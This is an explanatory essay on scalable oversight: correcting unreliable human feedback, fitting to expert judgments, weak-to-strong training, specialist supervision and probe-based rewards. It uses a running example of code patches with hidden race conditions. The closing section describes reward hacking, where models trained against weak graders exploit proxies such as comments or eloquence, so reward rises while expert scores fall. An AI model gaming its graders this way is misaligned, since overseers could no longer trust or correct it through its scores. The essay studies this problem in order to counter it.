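The ordinary model sets α to 1 for everyone. The expert's scores for patches A and B differ by 6, so a rater with an α of 1 would prefer A 99.8% of the time. A rater with an α of 0.1 would prefer it 65% of the time, and one with an α of 0 would choose at random. A negative α describes someone who tends to prefer the worse output. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also describes an alternative in which each rater reports the preference that fits the scores with probability *q* and the opposite otherwise.

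A single α per rater doesn't solve the problem of unseen features, because the same person can judge one feature reliably and miss another. An overseer who always picks the more readable patch gets a high α for consistency. If that overseer is indifferent between A and B, the model counts the indifference as good evidence that race conditions don't matter. Avoiding this requires a reliability estimate that depends on the comparison as well as the person.

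Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. They point out that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to its factual correctness. In tests where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual correctness than those produced by existing methods.

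Such a method can recover the weight of factual correctness if annotators can check some facts but not others. It learns mainly from the comparisons where they can check the facts, and discounts those that length or flattery probably decided. If annotators could never tell true claims from false ones, discounting would remove the misleading comparisons and leave nothing to learn from. So the improvement suggests that factual correctness, or something closely tied to it, affected some of the judgments. The adjustment therefore works best on features that people notice some of the time, such as race conditions that an overseer recognizes in short patches but not in long ones.

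Some newer methods rely more on agreement. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that common training methods treat contested comparisons the same way as unanimous ones. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to reflect the true collective preference and weights it by that probability when training the language model. Weighting by agreement is sensible if disagreement comes from carelessness. But if one programmer among ten overseers prefers the patch with the lock, that dissenting label is the only trace of the race condition in the data, and a method that weights labels by agreement will give it the least weight.

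### Fitting to a few expert judgments

A developer who can get some expert judgments can stop relying on agreement among non-experts. The simplest approach is to have experts score a sample of the outputs, then replace each non-expert score with the average expert score of the sampled outputs that received it. In the four-patch example, the overseer gave A and B a 4, C a 1 and D a 3. The expert gave A a 3, B a −3, C a 2 and D a 1. The corrected score is therefore 0 for both A and B, the average of their expert scores, 2 for C and 1 for D.

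This correctly puts C above D, and the developer learns not to trust a 4. The developer still can't tell which of the two patches with a 4 is dangerous. But if overseers report the same features for two patches and a consistent expert scores them very differently, as with the 3 and −3 here, the expert is probably using something the overseers don't see. The developer then knows that new weights won't be enough, and can send patches of this kind to an expert.

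Experts can also explain their judgments, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes an attempt to turn such explanations into rules for an automated judge of AI-written news answers. Experts assessed examples and explained their reasoning in interviews, which the researchers used to write standards. To rate an answer's sources, the judge classifies each as one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and records whether a government controls it. The experts designed a formula that combines these observations into a score from 0 to 100. As with Einhorn's formula for the pathologists' codes, observing a feature is separate from weighting it.

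The researchers compared this judge with two AI coding agents that had written their own rubrics from a short description of the task.

| | Judge with expert standards | Claude's own rubric | Codex's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts' ranking of sources | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Agreement on which sources are bad (κ) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Average error in an answer's sourcing score (0–100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

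Expert guidance clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether the experts' words helped more than their verdicts alone would have. The two agents had no expert labels either, so a judge trained only on the experts' verdicts might have done just as well. Some of the gap also comes from conventions, since nobody could work out from a short task description exactly which kinds of outlet these experts would class as bad.

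In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) come closer to separating words from scores. They used a strong AI model as the expert and trained weaker models to write short stories or plans for AI safety experiments. Having real experts grade every output would be too expensive, so a grader built from the weaker model supplied the reward during training. The researchers measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

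For stories, an untrained grader achieved 8%. A written rubric describing what to look for and how much it should count raised this to at most 35%. Training the grader on thousands of the expert's written assessments achieved about 80%, and training it on more data achieved 100%. Removing the numerical scores from the assessments made no difference, as long as the written feedback stayed in.

Leaving out written feedback made a large difference. A grader trained only on the expert's scores started with 20,000 of them, more than six times as many examples as the grader trained only on written feedback. Yet whenever the researchers trained the story-writing model against it, the stories began getting worse by the expert's standards within 200 steps. Retraining the grader on fresh scores fixed the problem only briefly.

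One explanation is that the words identify features. A developer can tell from an expert's score of −3 that something is wrong with patch B, but needs a comment like "two copies can read the balance before either saves it" to learn what is wrong and where. Suppose a developer has verdicts on ten patches, and a million unrelated yes-or-no properties could explain them, each present in half of all patches. About a thousand (1,000,000/2¹⁰) will match all ten verdicts by chance. A one-sentence explanation can rule out nearly all of them.

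But the graders that learned from words also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, whereas the grader that learned from scores predicted a number directly. That reasoning might explain some of the difference in results even if the expert named no new features. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice and tested the scores-only grader on stories alone.

For the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than an ordinary grading prompt, and a grader that had learned from thousands of assessments did much better than one given a description of what to look for. Hannah and Brooks found something similar in their experiment with imaginary animals, where names of features were a poor substitute for examples. Language models may differ from people here, but these results don't support the hope that a page of instructions can replace practice.

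### Training a strong model on weak labels

All these methods still depend on someone noticing the feature. In *weak-to-strong training*, developers try to avoid this by training a strong model on labels from judges who know less than it does, hoping that it will do better than they do. According to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, this may work by drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has. Unlike reweighting, this method can find things in the patch that the overseers missed, because the strong model reads the patch itself.

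The favorable case is an overseer who notices a feature only some of the time. Suppose overseers share the expert's weights but notice only a third of race conditions, at random. On average they take off 2 points for a race condition instead of 6. A strong model that can detect every race condition can't predict which ones the overseers will notice, so the best it can do is take off 2 points every time. It then scores patch B at 1 and patch A at 3. The penalty is still too small, but the model applies it to every faulty patch, while the overseers penalize only a third of them. Goldberg's formulas improved on clinicians in much the same way, by applying their weights consistently.

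If the overseers never notice race conditions, the same training teaches the strong model that race conditions don't matter. The model may detect the flaw in B perfectly and still score B the same as A, because the overseers rated them equally. The model will also copy the overseers' misweighting of features, since an overseer who always favors readable code gives it a consistent pattern to learn.

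Weak labels could restore a feature that no overseer sees if the strong model already has a general concept of correct code, one that covers race conditions as well as the crashes and wrong totals that overseers do notice. Suppose 2% of the training patches have a race condition and no other flaw, and the overseers approve all of these. The rule "prefer correct code" then fits 98% of the labels, while "prefer code that looks correct to these overseers" fits all of them. A strong model might still settle on correctness because the concept is simple and already available. But each patch with a race condition is evidence against that rule, and further training on the same labels pushes the model toward copying the overseers' errors.

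A developer can reduce this pressure by leaving patches that overseers are likely to get wrong out of the training set. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also describes *easy-to-hard generalization*, which trains an evaluator on easier problems and uses it on harder ones. If the training set contains only short patches, where overseers see the race conditions, no label contradicts the rule that correct code is better. The developer has to hope that the model also applies the rule to long patches, which is hard to check without an expert.

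Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people who had little time. They conclude that improving the training examples over several rounds helps more than the usual training on preferences. People short of time probably have many of the concepts they need and miss different things on different occasions. That is closer to the favorable case than to a non-programmer who has never heard of a race condition, so results from rushed people may be too optimistic about supervision by such a non-programmer.

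### Adding observations

If nobody's ratings reflect a feature, recovering it requires another look at the outputs. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes dividing this work among specialists who each know one area. For a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis, a heart specialist may not know the right answer but can rule out heart disease.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers. The developer picks one answer at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist rules it out, the developer checks whether the AI system had chosen it. A system that answers correctly never chooses an answer that a specialist has rightly ruled out. A system that answers wrongly chooses it with a probability of 1/(*K* − 1), if the specialists are picked at random. So if the system is right with probability *A*, it avoids the ruled-out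 answer with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. The developer can estimate this accuracy without anyone knowing the correct answers, but matching the precision of an estimate from correct answers takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

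The researchers also used these estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones. But they generated the specialists' answers from answer keys, so nobody knows how reliably real specialists would rule things out. The method also covers only features that fall within some specialist's area. In the paper's example, engineers each confirm that a bug didn't come from their own component. If the bug is a race condition between two components, both engineers might honestly say their part is fine.

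The AI system itself is another source of observations. A language model may represent internally that a claim is doubtful even when its output states the claim without qualification. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used these internal representations to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a Google model. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize claims that were probably false and to evaluate attempts to correct them. They then used the probes' outputs as the reward for training Gemma 3.

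With the whole system running, the trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it prevented later errors, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Judging a correction with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as judging it with the stronger model that had labeled the training data.

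That stronger model could search the web, so it could observe whether a claim was true. If non-experts had supplied the labels instead, the probes might have learned to recognize claims that look true to non-experts. Probes can therefore extend a few good observations to many outputs with little compute, but a labeler has to make those observations first. Prasad and colleagues argue that probes need few labels and are less likely to learn the wrong pattern, because they are simple and build on what the model already represents. Needing few labels might make it practical to get them from experts.

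Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's features in place of the overseer's, to combine the AI model's observations with the overseer's values. They prove that this works if the same fixed weighted sum can turn the AI model's features into the overseer's both for what is true of an output and for what the overseer believes about it.

Suppose the overseer cares whether money can go missing, and the AI model represents "unprotected write" and "rounding error" separately. The overseer's feature might be the sum of the two. In patch B the true values are 1 and 0, so money can go missing. The overseer noticed neither problem, so the believed values are 0 and 0, and the overseer thinks the money is safe. The AI model has to get both pairs of values right, so it must find the flaw and predict what the overseer will overlook. If it does, and the feedback covers enough different cases to leave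 no ambiguity, the developer can recover the correct score. This is a theoretical result, so how well a large model can predict an overseer's blind spots remains an open question.

### What training does to proxy features

A correction that gives weight to proxy features can match expert judgments well on existing outputs and still fail in training, as happened with the comment about simultaneous access. As the developer fits the expert's scores more closely, the correction may depend more on these proxies.

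We can see how the failure develops by following that example over many rounds of training. The patches start with the same mix of locks and comments as before, and the reward is again F + 2T + 3.6 × (comment). All patches pass their tests, and the lock lowers readability from 1 to 0.9. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of patch by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

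| Rounds of training | Average reward | Patches with a lock | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 50% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 6.42 | 77% | 1.52 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 20 | 6.56 | 35% | −0.93 |
| 50 | 6.60 | 3% | −2.85 |

In the first round, training favors commented patches, and most of these have locks, so the patches get much better. After that, nearly every patch has the comment, so it no longer distinguishes safe patches from dangerous ones. The remaining difference in reward is the 0.1 points a patch gains by leaving out the lock, so the reward keeps rising while the expert's score falls.

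When Ye and Benton trained models against an uncorrected weak grader, the expert's scores followed the same pattern, rising at first and starting to drop within a few hundred steps. To explain this, they derive that, to a first approximation, a training step improves the expert's score in proportion to the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores on the model's current outputs. That correlation fell during training, and it tended to fall faster with graders that were easier to exploit. A good correlation before training is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee that training will help.

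Reward models pick up features of style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model trained on about 160,000 human comparisons meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. With other features held constant, a harmless response scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, and an eloquent response scored 0.81 points more than a plain one. Training on the comparisons had reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human choices.

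In 26% of the pairs, the reward model scored the response that the person had rejected higher. The person may have chosen badly in some of these pairs, since a separate AI model often agreed with the reward model. But a bonus for eloquence rewards better prose whether or not the content improves.

A developer can refuse to reward known proxies, at some loss of accuracy, but it is hard to list them all. Ye and Benton instead paused training at intervals, collected new expert feedback on the model's latest outputs and updated the grader. This worked well when they retrained the grader on written feedback. When they only rewrote its rubric, the first update helped but later ones added little, and they struggled to reverse the damage once a model had learned to exploit the grader.

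Deciding when to stop also takes expert judgments. Ye and Benton used about a hundred for each check in their experiments with rubrics. In the patch example, the best time to stop is shortly after the first round, but a developer who watches only the reward will see it rise through all fifty rounds.
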